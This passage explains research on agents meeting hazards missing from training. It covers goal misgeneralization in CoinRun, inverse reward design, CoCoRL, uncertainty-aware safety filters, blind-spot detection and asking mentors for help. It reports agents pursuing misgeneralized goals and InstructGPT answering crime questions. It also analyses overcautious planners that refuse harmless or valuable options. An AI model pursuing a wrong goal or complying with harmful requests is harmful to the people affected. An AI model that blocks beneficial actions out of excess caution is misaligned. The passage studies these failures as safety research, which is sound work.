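Suppose the old hazards are all red and hot, and each has a cost of 100. A linear learner that divides the cost evenly assigns 50 to redness and 50 to heat. It predicts a cost of 50 for the pipe, which is hot but not red, and 0 for the cable, which is neither, so it would probably avoid the pipe. A learner that assigns all 100 to redness predicts 0 for both.

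Some agents seem to rely mostly on colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of runs, excluding those in which it got stuck or had to pass through the line to reach the gem.

### An agent that foresees the harm

Some agents plan with two learned models, one that predicts the result of an action and one that assigns a reward to that result. Suppose such an agent correctly predicts that its shortcut will break a vase and takes the shortcut anyway. The explanation that it only lacked a limit on the means seems weak here, because the agent predicted the damage and gave the vase no value.

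If breakage occurred in the source task and was penalized, the agent has learned a reward that differs from the one in training, which is goal misgeneralization. If nothing ever broke, the agent had no data from which to learn the penalty. The vase is then a missing hazard, although the case also meets the formal definition of goal misgeneralization.

Better predictions don't solve the problem of a missing hazard. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that a more accurate model of the world would probably reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Similarly, a robot might avoid lava only because it wrongly thinks lava will stop it, and once it learns that it can get across,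 it will cross.

Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions, may have misgeneralized its goal when it competently answered questions about how to commit crimes. Ngo and colleagues call the example speculative. If the training data had few or no such questions, this was also a case of a missing hazard, because the model had little opportunity to learn that helpfulness has limits.

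### Lava on the way to the wrong place

Both failures can contribute to the same accident. Suppose an agent is trained on CoinRun levels that have no lava and always have the coin at the end. In the test level, the coin is halfway along, with a lava pit beyond it. The agent runs past the coin and falls into the pit.

Correcting either fault would have prevented the fall. With the right goal, the agent would have stopped at the coin, because touching it ends the level. A constraint against lava would have made it jump over the pit, though it would still have missed the coin. A developer who corrects only the goal will see no more falls on this level and may conclude that the agent is safe, but it will fall again when a coin lies on the far side of a pit.

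### Telling the two failures apart

An experimenter can separate the two failures by changing the hazard and the goal independently across four maps. Two maps have lava on the direct route and two don't. Within each pair, the goal is in its usual place on one map and somewhere else on the other. Every map should have a safe route to the goal.

| Map | Missing hazard only | Wrong goal only | Both |
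|---|---|---|---|
| No lava, usual goal | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
| Lava, usual goal | Touches lava | Goes around the lava to the goal | Touches lava |
| No lava, moved goal | Reaches the goal | Goes to the usual place | Goes to the usual place |
| Lava, moved goal | Touches lava on the way to the goal | Avoids lava and misses the goal | Touches lava if it lies on the way to the usual place |

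The map with the usual goal and no lava is a control. An agent that fails there has lost its skills, so the other three maps will reveal little about its goal. If an agent with a world model touches lava, the experimenter can also compare the model's prediction with what happened. A wrong prediction means the agent didn't understand lava, while a correct one means it had learned no reason to avoid it.

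A test that moves the goal should put it well away from the usual route. In Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, the agent with the wrong goal got the coin only 3.6 percentage points more often than a script that always moved right. With 1,000 levels each, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. If the coin is behind the starting point, an agent that always runs right will never get it, so a few dozen levels should be enough to show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or just running right.

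The experimenter can then check the diagnosis by retraining one copy of the agent on a few maps with lava and the goal in its usual place, and another copy on a few maps without lava and with the goal moved. If the agent's only problem was that lava was missing from training, just the first copy should stop touching lava. If its only problem was a wrong goal, just the second should start going to the right place.

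## Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

A robot can't learn that lava is dangerous from training data that contain no lava, but it can still avoid lava by following a general rule about unfamiliar things. Under a rule of *default caution*, the robot avoids anything its training data don't show to be safe, delays acting on it, or refers the decision to a person. The robot only has to recognize that lava is new, not that it burns. The drawback is that the same rule keeps the robot away from new things that are harmless or useful.

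### A written reward as evidence

Alice, the engineer, expected only lawns and dirt paths, so she wrote a reward function without a penalty for lava. A robot that takes this function literally will cross lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose *inverse reward design*, in which the robot treats the written function as evidence about the reward Alice really wants. The function is reliable evidence only for the environment she had in mind, because that is where she would have checked the robot's behaviour.

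The method assumes that designers tend to write functions that work well in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is the average return, measured by the *true* reward, that a robot earns in the training environment by following the written reward. β measures how good a designer Alice is. At β = 0 she picks a reward function at random, and as β grows she picks the best one more reliably. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

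Suppose Alice has the source map in mind and can include or omit a penalty for grass and one for lava. With a grass penalty, the robot takes the dirt route, for a return of −6. Without one, it takes the grass route, which has a travel return of −4. If grass does 10 points of damage, the grass route's true return is −14, and with β = 1 Alice includes the penalty 99.97 per cent of the time. If grass is harmless, the grass route's true return stays at −4, and she includes the penalty only 12 per cent of the time. She did include it, which raises the odds that grass is harmful by a factor of 8.4.

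A lava penalty would not change the robot's route on that map. Alice is therefore just as likely to leave the penalty out as to include it, whether or not lava is harmful, so the robot cannot infer from a missing penalty that lava is safe or dangerous.

The exact calculation is usually infeasible, because the robot would have to plan a route for every reward function Alice might have written. One of the paper's approximations treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations. The robot plans a route with the written reward, then reasons as if it had watched someone take that route β times. With β = 10, it learns about as much as it would from ten real demonstrations, and it still learns nothing about lava. The protection comes from how the robot plans once it treats the lava weight as uncertain.

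### Planning for the worst case

Maximising the expected reward would ignore this uncertainty, because it gives the same plan as a single reward function with average weights. If there is a 1 per cent chance that lava carries a penalty of 100 points, the average penalty is 1 point, and the robot takes the shortcut for an expected return of −5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample reward functions from the robot's beliefs and choose the path whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. For example, the sample might contain three functions that differ only in the value they assign to lava.

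| Route on the target map | Lava costs nothing | Lava costs 100 | Lava earns 50 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava shortcut | −4 | −104 | 46 | −104 |
| Dirt | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The robot takes the dirt route. The sample includes a function that rewards lava because nothing on the source map rules that out either.

The robot can pick the worst function once for the whole route or separately at each step. Picking at each step is more pessimistic, because a different function can apply to each tile. It was substantially more robust in the paper's preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because a small sample often contains a function that heavily penalizes lava, but rarely one that heavily penalizes every doubtful terrain.

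Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to every option's reward under one of the reward functions never changes which option is best on average, but it can change which has the best worst case. Suppose the robot is choosing between dirt and gravel and has sampled two reward functions. Function A rates gravel 2 points above dirt, and function B rates it 1 point below.

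| Option set to zero | Option | Function A | Function B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | Dirt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirt | Gravel | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Gravel | Dirt | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Gravel | Gravel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both halves of the table describe the same preferences, but the robot chooses dirt in the top half and gravel in the bottom half. It chooses whichever option is set to zero, unless the other scores higher under every function in the sample. The reference point therefore determines the robot's fallback when the functions disagree, and an engineer who encodes the features without considering this will set it by accident.

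Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. If the starting state counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. If the average behaviour from training counts as zero, it tries to repeat what it would have done in training. The third option scores each path against all the other paths available under the same function. The training average worked best, probably because the training and test maps were similar. The researchers expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

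### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The true reward was for reaching a target quickly while staying off grass and lava. The measure was the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava, and the comparison was a robot that took the written reward literally. The experiment had four conditions.

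| Condition | What the robot receives | How lava appears |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | An indicator that was always 0 in training |
| Reward hacking | Three indicators from each of two sensors | Grass to one sensor, target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per tile | An unfamiliar combination of numbers |
| Classifier | The same numbers, sorted into dirt, grass or target | One of the three familiar labels |

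The paper shows the shares in a bar chart and gives no numbers for them in the text. With indicators, inverse reward design made the robot avoid lava in the side-effects condition and step less often on the deceptive tiles in the reward-hacking condition. Results with raw observations were essentially the same. The classifier condition was much harder for every method.

The reward-hacking condition resembles CoinRun because two features always went together in training. In the linear version of CoinRun, reaching both the coin and the end of the level is worth 10 under every reward function that fits the training data, but reaching only one of them might be worth nothing. A worst-case planner would therefore head for a coin at the end of the level if there was one. In Lavaland, the robot likewise went to the target that both sensors recognised.

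With raw observations, Alice's examples determine the weights only along the directions in which dirt, grass and target differ. Lava readings probably lie partly in other directions, where the sampled functions disagree, so the robot avoids lava even though it has no indicator for it.

The classifier removes most of that signal by giving every lava tile a familiar label. A robot that follows its reward literally can be drawn into lava if even one nearby lava tile is labelled "target". If 5 per cent of lava tiles are mislabelled this way, a map with 20 lava tiles has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one. Inverse reward design also did worse because it had to work from the classifier's labels. These are not a linear function of the readings, which made it harder to find the rewards that fit and to work out where they were uncertain.

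The Lavaland test favours caution because lava was the only new terrain on the test maps and detours didn't affect the score, so a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would have scored perfectly. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot received terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no linear function of those values would represent the true reward well.

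### Mixtures of safe behaviour

A cautious constraint can serve the same purpose as a cautious planner. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), which learns constraints from several safe demonstrators, whose rewards may differ and need not be known.

CoCoRL summarises each demonstrator by *feature totals*, such as the expected number of steps on dirt, grass and lava, with later steps counting for slightly less. It allows a new policy only if its totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones. For example, if one demonstrator takes 6 steps on dirt and another takes 8, a route with 7 steps on dirt is allowed, even if nobody has walked it (ignoring the discount on later steps). Neither demonstrator touches lava, and an average of zeros is zero,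 so CoCoRL rules out any route across lava. It rules out grass for the same reason, even though the demonstrators avoided grass on purpose and never encountered lava.

Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in this set is safe if the demonstrators were safe and each cost is a weighted sum of the features. For example, if two demonstrators have costs of 0.4 and 0.8 under a limit of 1, an equal mixture has a cost of 0.6. Other mixtures are also safe because a weighted average can't exceed the highest cost in it. The demonstrators don't have to be good at their tasks. The proof also applies to new dynamics if the features still determine the cost in the same way.

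A corollary shows that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the set, there are constraints that forbid it and rewards that make every demonstrator's behaviour optimal under those constraints, so the demonstrations can't rule out those constraints. This generalizes the argument about real lava and red paint.

But lava has to have its own feature. If the only features are steps and grass, a seven-step route across lava has the same totals as a seven-step route on dirt, and CoCoRL allows both. In a finite task, an engineer can make every state-action pair a feature, but then the new tiles on the target map have no counterpart in the demonstrations.

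A smaller gap comes from the implementation, which allows features that never varied to differ from their demonstrated value by a small tolerance. If each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, touching lava after 500 steps adds less than 0.007 to the total, so a tolerance of 0.01 would permit it.

### Whether the learner only replays the expert

Kim and colleagues find the approach elegant but object that it forces the learner to replay what the experts did. They think the approach can't meaningfully generalise and may do extremely badly on a new task.

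This is at least partly right. When the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, one of the demonstrated policies is always among the best in the set, because a linear function on a polygon reaches its maximum at a corner. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal imitator, which remembers every demonstrator and copies the best one for the new task, would then return the same policies as CoCoRL. In their grid experiments, the two performed identically, even with new goals.

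CoCoRL and the imitator performed differently when the dynamics changed. In one test, the demonstrations came from a grid where the robot sometimes moved at random, and the new grid had no such randomness. The imitator broke the constraints, while CoCoRL stayed within them. In a driving simulation, the demonstrators only turned left or right at a junction, and the learner then had to go straight on. CoCoRL did much better at this than the imitator, so it was probably doing more than replaying the demonstrations. However, it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high returns.

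Lindner and colleagues also prove a convergence result, which concerns the gap between CoCoRL's return and the best safe return. Suppose the demonstrators are optimal, rewards are linear, and new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' tasks. Let v be the number of corners of the true safe set. The chance of any gap is then at most δ once there are at least

k = log(δ/v) / log(1 − δ/v)

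demonstrations. With 10 corners and δ at 5 per cent, k is about 1,060. The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features.

The theorem answers the objection for tasks like those already demonstrated, but Kim and colleagues are worried about tasks that differ. If the only safe way to a new goal crosses a metal bridge, and bridges have a feature that is zero in every demonstration, CoCoRL will not allow the bridge, however many such demonstrations it gets. The transfer tests changed the goals, the randomness of movement and the aggressiveness of other drivers, but none introduced a new hazard, so only the theorem supports the claim that CoCoRL would exclude lava.

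### The price of caution

Crossing an unfamiliar patch on the shortcut is worthwhile only if the chance p that it is dangerous is below 2 per cent, the same threshold as for lava that looks like dirt. The threshold is the number of points the shortcut saves divided by the number lava takes away, here 2 divided by 100. It would be 0.2 per cent if lava took away 1,000 points, and 20 per cent if the detour took away 20 points instead of 2.

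Worst-case planning has no explicit threshold, but the sample size can act as one. Suppose p is 2 per cent, and the robot's beliefs match it. A sample of 10 reward functions then has an 18 per cent chance of including one that penalises the patch, while a sample of 100 has an 87 per cent chance. So the robot will usually cross the patch with the small sample and avoid it with the large one, even though its beliefs are the same.

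Now suppose the patch is harmless gravel, but the robot knows only that 5 per cent of unfamiliar surfaces are dangerous. For a single trip, the robot should take the detour, because crossing has an expected cost of 5 and saves 2. But if the robot will make the same trip many times, it can try the gravel once and then know. Assume that one crossing settles the question, and that a robot that gets hurt survives and takes the dirt route from then on. Over N trips, the expected gain from trying is

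2 − 100p + (1 − p) · 2(N − 1)

With p at 5 per cent, the expected gain from trying the gravel is positive if the robot expects to make at least three trips. If the damage were 10,000 instead of 100, it would need to expect at least 264 trips. A planner that always assumes the worst never tries the gravel and loses 200 points over 100 trips, twice the damage from touching lava once.

An unfamiliar object can also be valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold along with the lava. Suppose something glowing on the shortcut has a 10 per cent chance of being gold worth 50 points, a 5 per cent chance of being lava, and is otherwise harmless. The shortcut saves 2 points, the chance of gold adds 5 and the risk of lava subtracts 5, so crossing gains 2 points on average. A worst-case planner still takes the detour.

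Some planners subtract the variance of the sampled rewards from their average instead of using the worst case. This can make a robot avoid an object that might be valuable and can't do harm. If an object is equally likely to be worth 0 or 50 points, its average value is 25 and its variance is 625. With a coefficient of 1 on the variance, the planner scores the object at −600, while worst-case planning would score it at 0. The result also depends on the units, because doubling all the rewards doubles the average but quadruples the variance.

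*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tested both kinds of planner on small grid maps. Subtracting the variance with a coefficient of 1 gave the best balance of reward and certainty. With a coefficient of 100, or when planning for the worst of 100 sampled rewards, the robot tended to stay near its starting point. Liampas calls this *blindness to success* and warns that if the penalty on uncertainty is high enough, the robot might prefer an action that is certain to do harm to one that is probably fine. This was a small study by a single author, but the arithmetic in the gift example raises the same concern.

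All these calculations need a value for p, which someone has to estimate from experience outside the source task.

### Safety filters that count uncertainty as failure

Seo and colleagues measured how much caution hinders a robot. Their filter checks each action the robot's ordinary policy proposes and replaces any that look too risky. It counts strong disagreement among its learned models as a failure.

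The filter gives each predicted situation a safety margin

margin = min( m, κ · (ε − u) )

where m is positive if a learned classifier sees no known failure, u is the disagreement among the models, ε is the highest disagreement the engineer accepts, and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if either a known failure or too much disagreement occurs. The robot then works out, entirely within its learned model, how low the margin would fall in future even if it did its best to stay safe. If a proposed action would bring this value down to about zero or less, a fallback policy takes over. In effect, the filter learns a backward reachable tube around unfamiliar situations as well as known failures, so it can intervene before the robot reaches them.

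They tested several versions on the simulated task with the stack of three blocks, with 1,000 runs each.

| What the filter avoids | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished runs | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and model disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and variance of predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

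Adding disagreement cut failures by a third compared with a filter that avoided only known failures, and it increased successes. However, the robot ran out of time more often, and the filter overrode more than a third of its actions.

The variance of the predictions is a cruder measure, which Seo and colleagues say mixes up lack of data with randomness in the world. The filter that used it had slightly fewer failures than the other uncertainty-aware filter but far more unfinished runs, and it had fewer successes than using no filter at all. Suppose a success earns 1 point, an unfinished run earns 0 and a failure loses C points. The variance filter then scores 0.54 − 0.18C and the other scores 0.72 − 0.20C, so the variance filter is better only if a failure loses more than 9 points. Even that advantage could be due to chance, because the failure rates differ by only two percentage points.

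Caution can also fail to improve safety. Another method in the same test used generally pessimistic value estimates without measuring uncertainty. It replaced 55 per cent of the actions, but the robot still failed in 41 per cent of runs, the same rate as without a filter.

Seo and colleagues also had the gravel problem. In one driving simulation, the car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of a small map and could safely leave the map to do so. The area outside was unfamiliar, so the filter would have penalised harmless escapes. They used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. This was reasonable in a simulation, but it relied on people knowing that this unfamiliar area was safe.

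In a test with a real robot arm, researchers trained the filter on 720 recordings of the block-stacking game Jenga, 90 of which ended in failure. They then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with one that avoided only known failures.

### When stopping is dangerous

Even the fallback policy may have no familiar action left. Seo and colleagues propose that the robot then halt and call for a person. In their Jenga demonstrations, the robot halted when images were very unlike the training data, but not when a block was a new colour.

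Systems in this work often fall back on inaction. A planner that uses the starting state as its reference point tries to stay in place, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider desirable. In Lindner and colleagues' driving simulation, the program sometimes found no policy within the safe set. The car then stopped before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward. A robot arm that stops beside a tower and a car that waits at a junction lose only time. But if the car stopped in the middle of the junction, other traffic might hit it, and a four-legged robot that froze in mid-stride would probably fall over.

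When stopping is also risky, the robot has to compare the two risks. Suppose a warehouse is on fire and the only exit leads across unfamiliar rubble. If staying has a 30 per cent chance of destroying the robot, the robot should cross whenever the rubble has a lower chance of doing so (ignoring the small penalty for travel). The threshold on the lava map was only 2 per cent because the robot could take a safe detour there. Worst-case planning works poorly in the warehouse. Both options could destroy the robot, so their worst cases differ only by the travel penalty, and the robot would stay in the fire to avoid it.

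A robot can avoid some of these situations if it is cautious early enough. The car with good brakes in the tree example needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If its camera can recognise unfamiliar ground only 6 metres ahead, the car will still be going at 6.3 metres per second when it reaches that ground. To be sure of stopping in time, it must never drive faster than about 7.7 metres per second, even where everything in view is familiar. The filter of Seo and colleagues also looks ahead, but only as far as its learned model can predict.

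A car on a motorway needs a better fallback than stopping in its lane, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder. But it has to practise this in the source task, because if it has never driven on a hard shoulder, default caution will also rule out the shoulder as unfamiliar.

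## Asking a person before acting

A robot that halts in front of an unfamiliar patch could ask a person whether the patch is safe. But some dangers look familiar, so the robot also needs another way to know when to ask. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) addresses this problem, using the example of a driving agent whose simulator contained no ambulances or fire engines. On a real road, the agent perceives the same situation with or without an ambulance, so it drives on when it should pull over.

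This is aliasing, so more training with the same inputs can't fix it. A person who can see the ambulance knows which action is right, so the agent only needs to learn when to ask.

Let π(s) be the action the agent has learned for a situation s, as the agent perceives it. Then s is a blind spot if

A(w, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real state w that looks like s to the agent

where A is 1 if an action is unacceptable in that real state and 0 otherwise. One bad case is enough. An ordinary stretch of road is a blind spot if it looks the same to the agent with an ambulance on it, even if an ambulance comes by only once a year.

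An overseer with a full view of the target task gives the agent feedback on that task, and the agent uses the feedback to learn where its blind spots are.

### Why "safe" labels never prove safety

If the overseer judges the agent's own actions, a truly safe situation never gets an "unsafe" label, so a single one proves that the situation is a blind spot. A "safe" label is much weaker evidence, because there may have been no ambulance at that moment. Robohub's *Identifying artificial intelligence blind spots* explains that a majority vote would ignore this difference and mark the ambulance situation as safe if the agent acted correctly nine times out of ten.

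The researchers instead used the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a method from 1979 for combining unreliable labels. It alternates between two steps until the results settle. In one step, it estimates the share α of situations that are blind spots and the chance u that a label in a blind spot is "unsafe". In the other, it uses these numbers to estimate the probability that each situation is a blind spot. The general equations are in the journal version of the work, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020). For a situation with n "safe" labels and no "unsafe" ones, they reduce to

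α(1 − u)ⁿ / ( α(1 − u)ⁿ + 1 − α )

Suppose α is 10 per cent. If an ambulance is there on 5 per cent of visits, 100 "safe" labels reduce the probability of a blind spot from 10 to 0.07 per cent. If it is there on one visit in a thousand, the probability is still 9.1 per cent after 100 labels and 3.9 per cent after 1,000, and it never reaches zero. The algorithm also has to estimate u from the labels, which it can't do if no ambulance came by while the overseer was labelling.

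Judging every action requires constant monitoring, so the agent can also learn by watching the overseer do the task. The agent labels a situation "unsafe" if it would have acted differently from the overseer. These labels are less reliable because two different actions can both be fine, so the algorithm must also estimate how often safe situations get labeled "unsafe".

A classifier then extends the map to situations without labels. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive, such as the size or colour of a vehicle. Blind spots are rare, so a classifier that labelled every situation safe would nearly always be right. To keep the classifier from learning to do this, the researchers repeated the rare examples in training. They set the threshold for asking so that the classifier flagged about as many blind spots in held-out data as the algorithm had estimated.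 When the classifier flags a situation, the agent asks the overseer what to do, does it, and continues on its own.

### Good demonstrators stay away from danger

The researchers tested the method in a version of FlappyBird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. In the simulator, the agent learned to fly high and swoop down to the low gaps. The target task added copper pipes, which the agent couldn't tell from steel ones. Because of strong wind, the agent lost 100 points for flying high near a low copper pipe.

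The overseer was a program that had learned the target task and had information about which pipes were copper. A strict overseer accepted only the best action, while a lenient one also accepted actions that weren't much worse.

| Agent | Score, strict | Steps with a question | Score, lenient | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
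| Trained on corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Trained on demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Trained on reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |

To give corrections, the overseer watched the agent fly and interrupted when it did something unacceptable. With a strict overseer, the agent then asked on a fifth of its steps and recovered about half of the difference between never asking and always asking. Its score of −147 was still far below 12.

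In reviewed demonstrations, the agent watched the overseer fly and then asked about every step on which it would have acted differently. With a lenient overseer, the agent did worse than if it had never asked, even though the review should have made the labels more accurate. The overseer approached copper pipes low from the start, while the agent would have climbed. The first few steps of a climb are harmless, so the lenient overseer accepted them. The agent therefore didn't ask before taking them and ended up flying high.

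The same thing happened in a second game, where the agent catches fruit, some of it bad. Good demonstrators keep away from bad fruit, so they provide no data from close to it. The review labelled the distant positions as safe, and the agent moved towards the fruit, where it had no labels to go by.

Without the review, every disagreement counted as a warning. The agent asked far too often for the wrong reasons, and scored much better.

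Corrections provide information about a hazard because the agent gets close to it before the overseer steps in. But this requires the overseer to recognise the hazard and react before any harm occurs.

### A theory of avoiding catastrophe by asking

Suppose an agent has two untried actions, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent ruin. If it can learn which is which only by trying one, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied what changes when the agent can ask a mentor.

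At each step, the agent observes a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and the product of these chances over all steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never observes μ, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. The aim is for the agent to complete the run without catastrophe nearly as often as the mentor would, while asking on a shrinking share of steps.

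The main assumption is *local generalization*. If m(x) is the mentor's action in x, then for any two situations x and x′

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

for some constant L. In words, what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe here as what the mentor would do here.

This assumption is not enough on its own. One can divide the possible situations into a great many small regions, so that the right action in one region reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks will have asked in only a few of them and must guess in the rest. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long run catastrophe becomes almost certain, even with a mentor who is perfectly safe. The mentor's policy therefore also has to come from a known class that isn't too complex. (The technical condition is a finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two measures of how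 many different patterns of answers a class can produce. With the VC dimension, the situations must also involve some randomness.)

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a simple rule. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. If the mentor has already chosen that action in a recorded situation within distance ε, the agent goes ahead, and otherwise it asks. (The ordinary algorithm also asks at random now and then, to keep learning.)

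When the agent acts on its own and makes a mistake, its action is at most L·ε less safe than the mentor's. If the ordinary algorithm makes R mistakes on average, the total extra risk is at most L·ε·R. The number of questions about unfamiliar situations grows in proportion to 1/εⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving ε halves the maximum loss of safety per mistake, but with ten dimensions it can multiply the number of these questions by about a thousand.

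If the agent chooses ε to suit the planned length of the run, T steps, both the total extra risk and the share of steps with a question approach zero as T grows. The bound on the share of questions shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n+2))

Reducing this bound tenfold requires a run a million times longer with two dimensions, and 10²² times longer with ten. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent may need far less help, but they guarantee very little for a robot with a camera, whose images have many more dimensions.

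The 2025 paper also extends the result to agents that must earn reward as well as survive. In a world where some steps are irreversible and no situation repeats exactly, the agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while it asks the mentor for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for environments with infinitely many states.

### When similar situations differ in danger

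If lava and dirt give the robot the same readings, the distance between them is zero. Local generalization then requires going straight ahead, as the mentor does on dirt, to be exactly as safe on lava as the mentor's detour. No value of L makes this true, so the theorem doesn't apply. The robot finds a perfect match among its recorded situations and walks onto the lava without asking. If lava has its own input, its distance from dirt is large, and the robot asks the first time it reaches lava.

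Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that treats size as an ordinary number could break the assumption. They reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't have to know this description, but it needs a reliable way to measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about, which they admit is difficult. Measuring that distance is most of the problem when a hazard was missing from training, because somebody has to decide which differences matter before anyone knows which ones are dangerous.

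Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that no algorithm can succeed if the similarity assumption is simply dropped, because even one mistake could then be fatal. They leave open whether another assumption could replace it.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested asking for help with the CoinRun agent that runs to the right-hand end of the level and ignores the coin. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels.

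The first experiments tested five ways of measuring how unsure the agent was about its next action. The agent asked for help when its confidence fell within, say, the lowest fifth of the values recorded during training. Agents using any of the five methods got the coin more often than an agent without help, and there was no significant difference between the methods.

When the threshold was set at the lowest fifth of confidence levels from training, the agent asked questions on almost exactly a fifth of the steps, and the match was similar at other thresholds. Its confidence was therefore distributed much as it had been in training, even though the coin had moved. It rarely asked when it came to the coin and asked most often at the far wall, after it had already run past the coin.

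A novelty detector did better than the five confidence measures, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw images. But it only matched an agent that asked at random, which also beat all five measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because they came early, before the agent had gone wrong.

Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to choose between the agent and the mentor, to find out how much better the timing could be. Both did far better than all other methods. One received the raw image and selected the mentor on 11.4 per cent of steps with the coin present and on none without it. The other received only the agent's internal features. It selected the mentor on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without, mostly near ledges, where the coin often was. They conclude that the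 agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all.

An agent trained without lava is unlikely to learn to represent it, and a rule that uses the agent's internal features to decide when to ask would then miss the lava. Asking at random works in CoinRun because help is useful at many points along the way, but it is a poor substitute at the edge of lava, where a single step is decisive. A robot that asks on a random 20 per cent of its steps would take that step without asking 80 per cent of the time.

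### Handing over to an expert in 19 environments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. It covered 23 methods and more than 2,600 trained policies in 19 environments: three grid puzzles, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. A novice that had mastered the training tasks faced changed versions of them, and at each step a learned rule gave control to either the novice or an expert. The rule had to be learned without access to the expert or the changed tasks.

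For every step the expert controlled, the researchers subtracted a fraction of the expert's average reward per step. They varied this fraction from 0 to 1 and combined the results into one score. When the fraction was 1, leaving the whole task to the expert gave a net reward of about zero.

No method for deciding when to ask a person performed best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple measures of the novice's confidence did significantly better than a novelty detector in 10 of the 19.

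The researchers chose among candidate rules before the test by simulating it on the training tasks. The novice took the expert's role, and a weaker copy, trained on fewer tasks, took the novice's. Methods that used this simulation performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. But the simulation can't prepare a rule for a hazard that was missing from training, because the weaker copy only makes mistakes with things that the training tasks contain. It also requires knowing how badly the novice does on the changed tasks, and the researchers left out environments in which they couldn't build a good enough weaker copy.

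Using real test results instead of the rehearsal to choose among the candidates made little difference in most environments. Replacing the candidates with neural networks trained on the test tasks, with the expert present, improved results substantially in 10 environments. Danesh and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules current methods consider are too simple. But because the networks were trained on the test tasks, some of the gain may have come from having the right data.

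### If the person is wrong, slow or always says yes

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the patch on its shortcut is lava. Taking the detour scores −6, and crossing without asking scores −9 on average. A question costs half a point of somebody's time. If the person always recognises lava, asking scores −4.6 on average, which is better than either. If the person misses lava with probability e, asking scores

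−4.6 − 4.9e

so it beats the detour as long as e is below about 29 per cent.

People can have blind spots too. In the kitchen experiment of *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, participants cooked dishes from memory with salt and sugar that the researchers had made indistinguishable, and they consistently made the same errors. If a robot had asked a participant which of the two it was holding, the participant could only have guessed. The theory guarantees only that the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor, so it doesn't remove this problem. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

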